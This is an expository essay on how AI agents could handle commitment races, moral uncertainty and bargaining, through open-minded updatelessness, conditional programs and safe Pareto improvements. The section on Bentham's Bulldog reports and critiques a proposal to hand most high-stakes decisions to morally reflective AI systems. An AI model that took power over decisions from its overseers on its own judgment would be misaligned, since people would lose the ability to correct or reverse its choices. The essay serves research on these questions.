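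Ahmed and Salow give an example in which even honest observation misleads. A clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 unmarked directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so when it points to 53 they learn only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so an even number seems more likely although the true number is odd. When the true number is even, an odd number seems more likely. Suppose this person is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. They would reject both without looking, but after a glance they would always buy the losing one.

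The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have. It is unknown whether moral arguments ever work this way. An AI that could judge moral arguments only roughly would have some reason to check whether its errors tended in one direction before trusting its judgments.

There may also be no true theory to find. If an agent would reach different values each time it repeated its reflection, r has no clear meaning, and reflection may replace values it cares about with others. The *Rabbit Hole* essay argues that people with firm moral convictions can lose something real by reopening them, while those who find every option arbitrary have nothing to lose. On this view, an agent without settled convictions has the most reason to keep its values open.

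### The case for AI values that stay open to argument

Several recent writers would rather leave the values of powerful AI systems open. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that people have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, so committing to one vision now "would be a great mistake". He proposes aiming instead for viatopia, his term for a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. In his main illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but if it does, the future is only 10% as good as it could be. Closing that gap would be worth 36 times as much as removing the risk of catastrophe. He says the figures are close to his own views, but concedes that the gap is probably harder to close.

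Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, treats ethics as an open inquiry in its written guidance for the model. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, the company hopes Claude will follow it. If not, it hopes Claude will follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed. Failing that, Claude should follow the ideals in the document, as people committed to them would refine them through reflection. The guidance therefore doesn't tie Claude to a particular moral theory.

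The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He would eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, but only after they had shown that they change their values in response to good reasons and don't want to lock in their current values without strong grounds to think them correct. He argues that past societies all made terrible moral mistakes and that ours probably has too. We would think it a catastrophe if an ancient society had been able to impose its values on every later one.

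If there are no moral truths, he would have the AI act as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, half of them become totalists, 30% hold a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, and 20% hold a critical-level theory. These shares would come from the result of reflection, unlike the 60/40 split of an AI that froze its present views. He guesses that a world run on a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of one run on the right values. If so, compromises like the one in the flooded mine are rare, and an AI that settled for a compromise early would lose a great deal.

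One objection is that such an AI might end up with values that people find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, unless somebody locks them in. He also suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided how to use more distant resources. The first reply shows that value change is not a problem specific to reflective AI, but not that an AI's reflection would change values for the better.

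Another objection is that nobody can check answers in ethics the way they can in many other fields, so training might not make AI systems better at it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether an AI surpasses the best human philosophers, and building tests of philosophical skill. Both methods might show that an AI argues well, but they would be weaker evidence that it reaches the truth, which is what r measures in the model, because philosophers disagree about the answers.

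He also acknowledges that handing over power could lock in an AI's narrow values if people could not take it back. He would train AI systems to worry about lock-in and, if the transfer came early, keep a legal way for people to reverse it.

His case for handing decisions to AI is partly that rapid technological change may require choices faster than people can make them. That pace would also leave the AI less time to reflect. If this cut r from 0.9 to 0.65, fixing only the share would be worth 0.39, slightly more than the 0.36 from fixing everything, and waiting would be worth 0.26. An AI that could not fix its share without also fixing its values would then have good reason to fix both, even at 60% confidence in those values.

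## Commitments that can be revised as understanding grows

An AI under that much time pressure might still avoid a permanent mistake if it could commit now and revise the commitment later. But a rival has little reason to adapt to a commitment that the AI can drop whenever it likes. Macé and colleagues look for a rule under which an agent could revise a commitment when it thinks of something it had missed, but would otherwise keep it.

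### Missing possibilities

An agent is uncertain when it doesn't know which of the possibilities it has considered is true, and unaware when there are possibilities it hasn't considered. A board game player who has never heard of a rule has no opinion about how likely it is, and he may discover it halfway through a game. The AI in the land dispute is uncertain between Kagan's view and Singer's, and unaware of every ethical theory it has never thought of.

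Evidence alone can't solve this problem. An agent usually learns by moving probability between the possibilities already on its list. When it adds a new one, it has to decide how probable everything on the longer list should have been from the start. It can prepare by setting aside some probability for "none of the above", and Macé and colleagues agree that it should, because this makes a rash commitment less likely. But the agent can't tell from that vague allowance what to do once it identifies a specific new possibility.

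Racing makes the problem worse because an agent that commits earlier has had less time to notice what it is missing. For instance, it may never have considered a rival's idea of fairness.

In Macé and colleagues' terms, a closed-minded agent ignores the discovery of possibilities it had not conceived of. An open-minded agent asks what its starting beliefs should have been, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under those beliefs. It can choose only among policies consistent with what it has already done, so it cannot take back a move.

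A closed-minded agent has the advantage of consistency, but if it learns of a rule that makes its plan impossible, it is left without instructions. It could then follow the nearest plan that is still possible, or become open-minded in such cases.

### A rival that never yields

Their main example adds an overlooked possibility to the game of Chicken against a perfect predictor. The AI, Alice, plans to hold firm whatever happens. She expects the rival to yield, which would give her 0. Yielding to a firm rival would give her −1, and a crash would give her −10.

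When the rival holds firm, which Alice had thought impossible, she conceives of a type of rival that holds firm whatever it predicts. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", but such a rival could be rational. It might have unusual preferences or have bound itself earlier to a principle of fairness that Alice had never considered. They also apply the label to a rival that wrongly predicted she would yield.

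If Alice simply made the best response to what she saw, she would yield, because −1 is better than −10. If she were closed-minded, she would hold firm. As an open-minded agent, she asks what probability p she should have given the crazy type at the start, and which policy would then have been best:

- Holding firm gives her 0 against an ordinary rival and −10 against a crazy one, or −10p on average.
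- Yielding to a firm rival gives her −1 against both types, since an ordinary rival predicts that she will yield and so holds firm.

She should therefore yield if p is greater than 1/10, and hold firm if it is smaller.

The calculation uses the probability Alice should have started with, even though she has since seen the rival hold firm. Suppose p is 5%. An ordinary rival would have predicted her resolve and yielded, so she can be almost sure that this one is crazy. She holds firm anyway and crashes. If she changed her mind whenever she saw a rival hold firm, every ordinary rival would hold firm instead of yielding.

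The answer depends heavily on p, and Macé and colleagues do not offer a theory of how to set it. If Alice gave every type of rival the same probability, p would be one half and she would yield, but they present this rule only as a simple illustration. More realistically, she might consider which processes produce bargainers and how often each produces a stubborn one. A commenter on their post pointed out that an ordinary rival that commits first behaves exactly like a crazy one. Alice should therefore expect to meet a fair number of rivals that behave this way in a commitment race.

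The same reasoning could have helped the two AIs that went to war over the meaning of bullying, where Agent B claimed 5 of the 10 units and Agent A claimed 6⅔. Suppose B had never heard of A's rule. When it meets A's demand, it can ask what share of rivals making that demand it should have expected to fight rather than take less. If B holds firm, it gets 5 from a rival that adapts and nothing from one that doesn't. If its policy is to give way, it gets 3⅓ from both. So B should give way if more than a third of such rivals would fight. The threshold is lower if a fight would leave B worse off than getting nothing.

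### Optimal or unexploitable

An ordinary rival that expects Alice to yield once she has thought of the crazy type can deliberately hold firm. The rival then gets 0 instead of −1, and Alice gets −1 instead of 0.

Macé and colleagues describe two versions of open-minded updatelessness. An agent following the ex-ante optimal version always adopts the policy that is best according to its revised starting beliefs. An agent following the unexploitable version does the same unless the change would let a rival profit by making the agent aware of something, in which case it keeps its old policy.

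The table shows how each kind of agent responds to a firm rival, with its average payoff over all the rivals it might meet.

| Alice's approach | 5% of rivals are crazy | 20% of rivals are crazy |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to what she sees | Yields, −1 | Yields, −1 |
| Closed-minded | Holds firm, −0.5 | Holds firm, −2 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | Holds firm, −0.5 | Yields, −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Holds firm, −0.5 | Holds firm, −2 |

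At 5%, the two open-minded versions agree, and Alice can be both optimal and unexploitable. At 20% she can't, because yielding is the only optimal policy and ordinary rivals can exploit every policy except holding firm. This kind of conflict can arise whenever an adversary can make an agent aware of something that changes its mind in the adversary's favour, and the change hurts the agent against that adversary but is still best on average over everyone it might have met.

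Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. They think the unexploitable version gives too much weight to avoiding losses to ordinary rivals. If Alice accepts her revised beliefs, she has to accept that the policy that follows from them will sometimes lead to such losses. The figures support their view in this case. When 20% of rivals are crazy, yielding lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against each of the other 80% and raises it by 9 against each crazy one. Averaged over all rivals, she loses 0.8 and gains 1.8.

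Committing before considering other strategies can itself invite exploitation. DiGiovanni describes an agent that worries about conflict and has never thought of Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers, so it commits to accepting any offer above 20%. A rival that knows this can keep almost 8 of the 10 units. If the agent had known and followed the rule, the rival would have done best to ask for 5.

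One commenter objected that in ordinary Chicken any way of revoking a commitment loses value. This is true if every rival is ordinary, because Alice then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues replied that she loses something to exploiters but still maximises the right expected value, the one she would have calculated at the start with a full list of possibilities. So the disagreement is largely about how many rivals are stubborn.

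### Racing to change each other's minds

Kokotajlo raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. If all agents follow a policy that depends on what they can conceive of, each can influence the others by doing something they had never imagined. An agent might commit to a strange and aggressive strategy because the others, once they learn of it, will add it to their list of possibilities, revise their starting beliefs and give way. Agents would then race to make such commitments, which would recreate the original problem.

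Macé and colleagues answered that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy rivals from the start. In that case, she would have planned to yield if they were common enough, and ordinary rivals would have taken advantage of that too. Kokotajlo compared this to being known to give in to threats. Someone who knew in advance that a threat was coming might also have wanted to give in, but would still wish not to be the kind of person people threaten.

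Their second answer was that an open-minded agent rewards others only for making it aware of things it would have wanted to know at the start. It therefore has less reason to fear that further thought will weaken its position, and can keep looking for possibilities it has missed.

Both answers seem right about Alice, but an ordinary rival still gains 1 by holding firm if she will yield. Open-mindedness puts Alice roughly where she would have been with full awareness, and agents with full awareness can still race to commit.

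The incentive is weaker than Kokotajlo's description might suggest, though, because shocking behaviour doesn't always work. In the Chicken example, a rival that yields gets −1. If it bluffs by holding firm, it gets 0 if Alice gives way and −10 if she decides crazy rivals are rarer than 1 in 10 and so holds firm too. A rival that cannot predict her perfectly should therefore bluff only if it is more than 90% sure she will give way. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that an agent's starting beliefs are harder to influence than its current ones, since an action the agent had already considered possible would not change its starting beliefs. He wanted to see in detail how much of the problem this solved, and expected it would not solve all of it.

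He also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate evidence about the world from reasoning about it. Suppose Alice works out by thought alone that her rival must be stubborn. She may have discovered a possibility, and should then revise her starting beliefs, or she may only have learned a fact, which an updateless agent should ignore. Macé and colleagues agreed that nobody knows how to set starting beliefs about matters of logic, but thought this was a problem for every decision theory that relies on such beliefs.

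### Why an updateless agent needs to learn

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) makes the strongest case for letting an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) revise its beliefs. The paper begins with a standard test called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that reliably predicts choices, flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid after tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land tails.

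In Demski's version, Omega comes back every week about the same coin flip. An updateless agent pays $100 every week forever, for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads. Demski expected readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, but some commenters were happy to keep paying, and he conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

He thinks a second example is more persuasive. Suppose an agent starts out believing that it has a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest evidence. The agent finds itself on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, it will follow their wishes anyway, because it judges its policy by its starting beliefs, which give weight to both worlds. An agent needs to start with a wide range of possibilities to learn which world it lives in, but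 that range will include many worlds as odd as this one. An updateless agent may keep acting on account of those worlds after it has seen that they aren't real.

A commenter replied that for every Lizard World there might be another that punishes the same behaviour, so the odd worlds might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the point, but he still thought imaginary worlds would often influence such an agent more than its knowledge of its own world, unless somebody designed its starting beliefs to prevent this.

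As a remedy, the agent could act on beliefs that lag behind its current ones. In its tenth year it might choose its policy by what it believed in its fifth, and in its twentieth by what it believed in its tenth. It would keep commitments for a long time but eventually take any given fact into account, so at some point it would stop paying Omega. Demski offers this rule to show what updatelessness lacks, without claiming that every rational agent should follow it.

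Demski's main argument concerns an AI that people build to act on the starting beliefs they hold themselves. They have narrowed these down to two candidates and cannot tell which is right, although the AI will be able to. If the AI acts on an even mixture of the two, the result will be catastrophic according to the correct one. The people would obviously want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and use it. He argues that everyone is in the AI's position, because nobody is certain which starting beliefs are right. An agent can therefore be updateless about coin flips and still learn which beliefs it should have had.

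A critic answered that no general rule can separate safe learning from unsafe learning, because a rival could punish an agent for discovering which beliefs it endorses as easily as for discovering anything else. If the agent refuses to learn in order to avoid the risk of exploitation, it risks being wrong forever.

Demski replied that an agent facing many such choices can take each option some of the time. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he imagines that Omega will come five times and that the agent has $500. He treats the agent after heads and the agent after tails as two parties and, as in the Nash bargaining solution, looks for the outcome that maximizes the product of what they end up with.

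| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. His critic accepted that an agent can divide its choices in this way, but insisted that it must still choose between learning and commitment each time.

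Even if open-mindedness is the right policy, an agent might not keep it. Macé and colleagues listed conditions under which it would want to close its mind, including a rival's respect for a fixed policy. Demski noted in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave their own decision theory unchanged. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results on when expected utility maximisers keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

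### Extending the idea to values

All of this concerns beliefs. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. That question matters for instructions like the AI's in the canary example, which is to hold firm unless its confidence in Singer's view passes 50%.

Suppose the AI then thinks of a third theory, on which wiping out a whole flock is worse than killing the same number of scattered birds. The loss from a fight would be 5 on Kagan's view, 20 on Singer's and 40 on the new one. The AI decides that it should have given the new theory 20% from the start, and reduces the other two in proportion.

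| | Kagan's view | Singer's view | Flock theory | Loss from a fight | AI holds firm if the chance of a firm rival is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | Unknown | 11 | 9.1% |
| After | 48% | 32% | 20% | 16.8 | 6.0% |

If the chance of a firm rival is 8%, the AI should now give way, but its instruction is to hold firm because its confidence in Singer's view has fallen to 32%. An AI open-minded about its values would replace the instruction with the one it should have written.

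Reducing confidence in the old theories proportionally follows reverse Bayesianism, a rule under which a new possibility leaves the ratios between the old ones' probabilities unchanged. Macé and colleagues find the rule plausible at first sight but cite critics who deny that it holds in general, since the discovery may bear on the old possibilities. For example, an argument that flocks matter might also weaken Kagan's case for ranking animals one by one. The AI should then reduce its confidence in Kagan's view by a larger proportion than its confidence in Singer's.

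Besides adding a new theory, the AI may hear a better argument for one it already knows, and updatelessness creates a problem here even if there is no rival. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) illustrates this with people who are building a superintelligence and know that human values favour either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Otherwise the result is worth nothing. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will be able to tell which they value.

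If each possible set of values applies only to the world where people hold it, the AI's best policy is to find out which values people hold and act on them. This is worth 95 on average, against 50 for always making rainbows. But someone who loves puppies might want puppies to exist even in a world where people loved rainbows. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours", a term he credits to a colleague. If both sets of values are nosy and give the other world as much weight as their own, the averages change.

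| Policy | Each set of values concerns its own world | Each set of values concerns both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, the updateless AI always makes rainbows. If people value puppies, it knows this within three seconds and makes rainbows anyway.

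Ethical theories are often "nosy", meaning that they assign value to what happens even in cases where the agent ends up rejecting them. Singer's view gives a canary the same weight whether or not the AI would favour Kagan's view after reflection. An updateless AI that was unsure between the two could therefore keep acting on whichever theory had the larger total value under its starting beliefs, whatever it concluded later.

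Demski's *Geometric UDT* proposes a bargain between the possible sets of values. Each is guaranteed what it would expect from an AI that simply acted on its latest evidence. Among the policies that improve on this for every set, the AI picks the one with the largest product of gains. With the figures above, more rainbows always means fewer puppies, so no such policy exists, and the AI makes whatever people turn out to value. The method has trouble when one set of values is the exact opposite of another. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product of gains is always zero and doesn't distinguish useful policies from useless ones.

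A commenter thought the AI was right to make rainbows, because if both sets of values care equally about every world, it shouldn't matter which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what people actually want. He argued that if the odds instead describe doubt about values people already have, a policy that serves the true values is better than one that only does well on average over the guesses.

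The same distinction decides whether the AI in the land dispute should let an argument change its 60/40 split between Kagan's view and Singer's.

As with arguments for Singer's view, a rival could mention the flock theory knowing that the AI will then give way. By Macé and colleagues' reasoning, the AI should still take the theory seriously if it would have wanted to know about it. But it has to judge how much confidence the theory deserved from the start, and it has less evidence for that judgment than Alice does, because she can at least ask how often bargainers have refused to yield in the past, while nobody has a comparable record of how often ethical theories turn out to be true.

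### Defining a wiser self

Macé and colleagues had allowed an agent to revise its policy when it thought of new possibilities or found better principles for setting its starting beliefs. In 2025, building on a suggestion by Clifton, DiGiovanni extended this to any improvement that a "maximally wise" version of the agent would endorse, which he calls really open-minded updatelessness. The agent would commit to whatever its wiser self would have chosen at the start, so it would not have to settle its philosophy before committing.

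The commitment still has to define wisdom, and the definition can be premature. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI defines its maximally wise self as having the AI's current list of possibilities, principles for setting starting probabilities, and view of what kinds of things exist. Years later, the AI stops fully accepting Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities that should be updated on evidence by a fixed rule. It no longer thinks in terms of starting probabilities, but its commitment refers to a self that does, so the AI has bound itself to Bayesianism without meaning to.

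An ethical commitment could go wrong in the same way. The AI with a 60/40 split has several ways to describe the wiser self whose choices it will follow, and each description fixes something different.

| The wiser self is one that | What the AI can still revise | What it has fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard every argument about Kagan's and Singer's views | Its confidence in each view | The list of theories |
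| Has considered every theory and maximises expected choiceworthiness | The list and its confidence in each theory | The rule for acting under moral uncertainty |
| Would be persuasive by the AI's present standards of argument | Its theories and its rule | Its standards of argument |
| Is wise, whatever that turns out to mean | Everything | Almost nothing |

An AI that chose the first description would never act on the flock theory, however good the case for it. An AI that chose the second would block neither shaft in the flooded mine as long as its confidence stayed near 60/40. If it later became convinced that an agent should act on its most credible theory, it would want to block Shaft A but would still be committed to blocking neither.

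The last description avoids these mistakes by giving the AI hardly any guidance. To work out what its wiser self would want, the AI would have to decide what wisdom is, the question it was trying to postpone. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that run into this circularity. They ask copies of themselves to reflect, then try to idealise their developers' views, and then can't say what "idealise" means.

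DiGiovanni thinks the trouble is that some philosophical views help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, yet cannot be checked against results. An AI can learn from seeing a bargaining method fail in a simulation, but no test shows whether a change of ethical view was progress, manipulation or aimless drift. He therefore leaves open which definition would be good enough to lock in, given how much an agent might lose by taking longer to improve it. He also warns that an agent under competitive pressure may make binding decisions before it has worked out how to be open-minded.

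A vague definition also weakens the commitment as a bargaining tool. A rival that reads "I will do whatever a maximally wise version of me would have chosen" can't easily predict whether the AI will hold firm, so it has less reason to yield. The AI can limit this problem by stating exactly when it will back down over the land, revising those terms only when it discovers a kind of rival it had not considered, and leaving its wiser self to decide how to use the land. This approach does not help if the two sides are bargaining over a successor's values.

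## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A conditional commitment is one where what an agent must do depends on what other agents commit to or do. An AI might bind itself to the rule "I cooperate if and only if you are committed to this same rule". The AI can then treat different rivals differently without ever revising the rule, so a rival can rely on it.

### Programs that read each other

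Such a rule can change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The table gives a common set of payoffs, with the agent's payoff listed first.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without any commitments, both betray and get 1. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let the players submit computer programs that could read each other's text before acting. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces betrayal and gets at most 1. Since neither gains by switching programs, the pair is a program equilibrium.

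Comparing source code is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs different. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that instead search for a mathematical proof about how the other program will behave. These programs can cooperate with ones written differently, but never with one that defects against them.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result that two such programs can cooperate, even though each does so only after proving that the other will. A program that searches for proofs up to a certain length cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough.

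Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that know only part of their opponent, such as a model that answers questions but keeps its weights hidden. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more stable cooperation and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population.

### Many stable outcomes

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is fairly clear which outcome the two players should aim for. Bargaining is harder because conditional commitments can stabilise many different deals. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves that, in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. This holds even if both players are free to play without committing.

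One of their examples is a game in which two players can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both relinquish, neither gets anything. No pair of definite choices gives both players more than 2. But the players can commit to a joint coin toss, in which each chooses heads or tails at random. One player takes the 10 if the choices match, and the other takes it if they differ. Neither can bias the result alone, and each gets 5 on average. If one player submits a different commitment, the other fights, and the player who deviated gets at most 2.

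Conditional commitments can also be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other, so each advertisement must specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

In the ten-unit game with a demand of 9, an agent that waits is guaranteed at least 1 unit. Conditional programs can therefore make any division from 9–1 to 1–9 stable. One pair of programs splits the units equally and demands 9 from anyone running a different program. Another pair gives the rival 9 and the agent 1, and responds to other programs with the same demand. In both cases, neither side can gain by switching programs.

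The agents then compete over which pair of programs to use. If the rival publishes its half of the 9–1 arrangement first, the agent's best response is to submit the other half and take 1 unit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that letting agents verify each other's decision procedures can make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

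Agreeing on a deal in advance is also hard if the parties expect different things to happen without one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. If each expects the other to yield, both may turn down a deal that would have spared them a crash.

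### Replacing the fight

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever their original bargaining strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022) for players who send representatives to bargain for them. The players can jointly change their representatives' instructions, including how the representatives value each outcome, without having to estimate how the representatives would have played.

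In the ten-unit game with a demand of 6, the method could work like this:

1. Each side decides how it would have bargained without any agreement, and gives its representative that strategy.
2. Before the bargaining starts, the two sides agree that if both demand 6, they will not fight. Each will take 2 units and they will give up the other 6.
3. The representatives bargain as if a clash still left them with nothing.
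4. If the demands clash anyway, each side gets 2 units instead of 0.

Each representative still commits 20% of the time, and both commit 4% of the time. Each side expects 4.88 units instead of 4.8. A side that commits while its rival waits still wins 6 units, and the two sides never have to discuss what a fair share would be.

The milder outcome could also be a simulated war whose result both sides honour. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, along with "counting coup", in which Plains warriors won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. In the land dispute, a simulated fight would spare the twenty canaries. The AI might still have held firm because of a 60/40 split that it later rejected, but the mistake would do less damage.

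The third step is essential because if the representatives know that a clash will give each of them f units and bargain accordingly, each commits with probability 1/(5 − f), and both sides can end up worse off.

| Units each gets in a clash | Each commits if it adjusts | Each expects if it adjusts | Each expects if it bargains as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 33% | 4.67 | 4.88 |
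| 4 | 100% | 4.00 | 4.96 |

When a clash brings 4 units, committing is never worse than waiting, so both sides always commit and always clash.

### Keeping the game the same

One way to avoid this problem is to improve every outcome without changing anyone's incentives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which the second player can also concede everything, leaving the first player with 8 and herself with 0. She would never choose this, because swerving always gives her more.

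| | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players bind themselves to an agreed way of acting on what they announce, and then each announces "dare" or "swerve". If the first player says "dare" and the second says "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 of the 8. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling never changes which choice is better for a player, so both have reason to announce the choice they would have made before. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better.

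The same method can't improve the ten-unit game. When the two sides avoid a clash, they already share all 10 units, so one side can gain only if the other loses. The payoffs of 4, 5 and 6 therefore have to stay the same, and any rescaling that keeps them the same also keeps the payoff from a clash at 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest letting the players sell an outside party a contract tied to the result. They prove that this makes an improvement possible in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't directly opposed. In the ten-unit game, the two sides could agree never to destroy anything and charge an investor 0.2 units for the right to 9 units if their demands clash.

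| | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5, 5 | 5.1, 5.1 |
| Agent commits, rival waits | 6, 4 | 6, 4.2 |
| Both commit | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Each payoff is now 0.9 times its old value, plus 0.6, so the two sides still clash 4% of the time, and each expects 4.92 units. The investor pays 0.2 and collects 0.36 units on average. However, the contract gives the investor a reason to provoke a clash.

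### Demands set with the fallback in mind

Agents might follow such an agreement exactly but choose a higher demand in the first place because they expect a soft landing. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A rival that expects it may refuse to take part, so he looks for conditions on how agents set their demands:

- Participation independence means that an agent's demand is what it would have been if its counterpart had not taken part.
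- Foreknowledge independence means that the demand is what the agent would have chosen if it had known from the start that its counterpart would not take part.

In the ten-unit game, neither side sees the other's choice, so refusing the agreement would not have changed the other side's demand. The agents therefore satisfy participation independence. But if they raise their chance of committing from 20% to 33% because they expect 2 units from a clash, they violate foreknowledge independence, and each side's expected payoff falls from 4.8 units without the agreement to 4.67 with it. This loss may be one reason to want foreknowledge independence, though DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is unclear.

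The parties might also propose different improvements. If one offers 2 units each and the other insists on 3 for itself and 1 for its rival, they have a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this through renegotiation. Each program follows its original strategy, and if that leads to conflict, they propose alternatives and adopt one that both proposed.

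The paper gives conditions under which each agent would rather take part and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely. When both sides demand 6, giving in leaves an agent with 4 units. Roughly, an agent accepts only alternatives that are no better for its rival than giving in would be, so the rival has little to gain by provoking a conflict. In the ten-unit game, both sides still commit every time if they take the fallback of 4 into account when setting their demands.

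The result also assumes that agents commit independently of each other, and that they don't expect rivals who stay out to bargain harder against those who take part. The second assumption has some support, because an agent can withhold the fallback from any rival that bargains harder. But a rival might see only whether the agent takes part, and not that the fallback is conditional, so it wouldn't be deterred. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

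### The 2026 research agenda

DiGiovanni wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements, published in April 2026, partly because he doubts that advanced AI systems will always agree on what is fair. With a safe Pareto improvement, each party can keep its own standard, but both lose less when the standards conflict. The two AIs that went to war over the definition of bullying could have kept their definitions and settled the dispute with a simulated war.

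He expects capable AI systems to use such methods by default, but he is not overwhelmingly confident. AI systems or people might first make crude commitments that rule these methods out. If the two AIs had committed to punishing bullies only by real force, they could not have accepted a simulation later. People might also unintentionally weaken other parties' incentives to agree.

He wants AI developers to keep the option open where doing so takes little effort, for example by including good material on the subject in training data or adding exceptions to rules that would otherwise forbid it. The center also plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without looking for safer alternatives when they have the time and tools to do so. Broader changes to how a model bargains could have harmful side effects, so the center concentrates on clear mistakes in reasoning.

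The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a short publication on its first tests of models, new explanatory material on the game theory, and work on a benchmark of how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni had found that current models mostly do this reasoning poorly, even with plenty of background material. The Center says that very limited capacity is holding the work back, and it is running a four-week course in August to attract more researchers. The update does not mention any AI developer that has adopted the proposals.

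### Showing private information only to safe rivals

Conditional programs work best when agents can inspect each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Revealing them may also be dangerous, since a rival can use what it learns.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, studied programs that reveal private information only to suitable counterparts. In their example, one country offers another a division of disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If the second country lets inspectors in, the inspectors will learn its strength but also find a weak point that the first country could attack. So a strong country may keep the inspectors out, receive an offer meant for a weak one, and go to war.

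Suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong second country would win a war 80% of the time, and fighting would use up resources worth 0.1 to each side. The second country expects 0.7 from fighting and the first expects 0.1. Both would prefer to divide the territory peacefully, with 0.8 going to the second country and 0.2 to the first. The second country could make its disclosure conditional, admitting inspectors only if the first had committed to accept that division and not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments like this can support efficient outcomes in cases where agents who can only reveal information unconditionally would keep it secret and waste resources.

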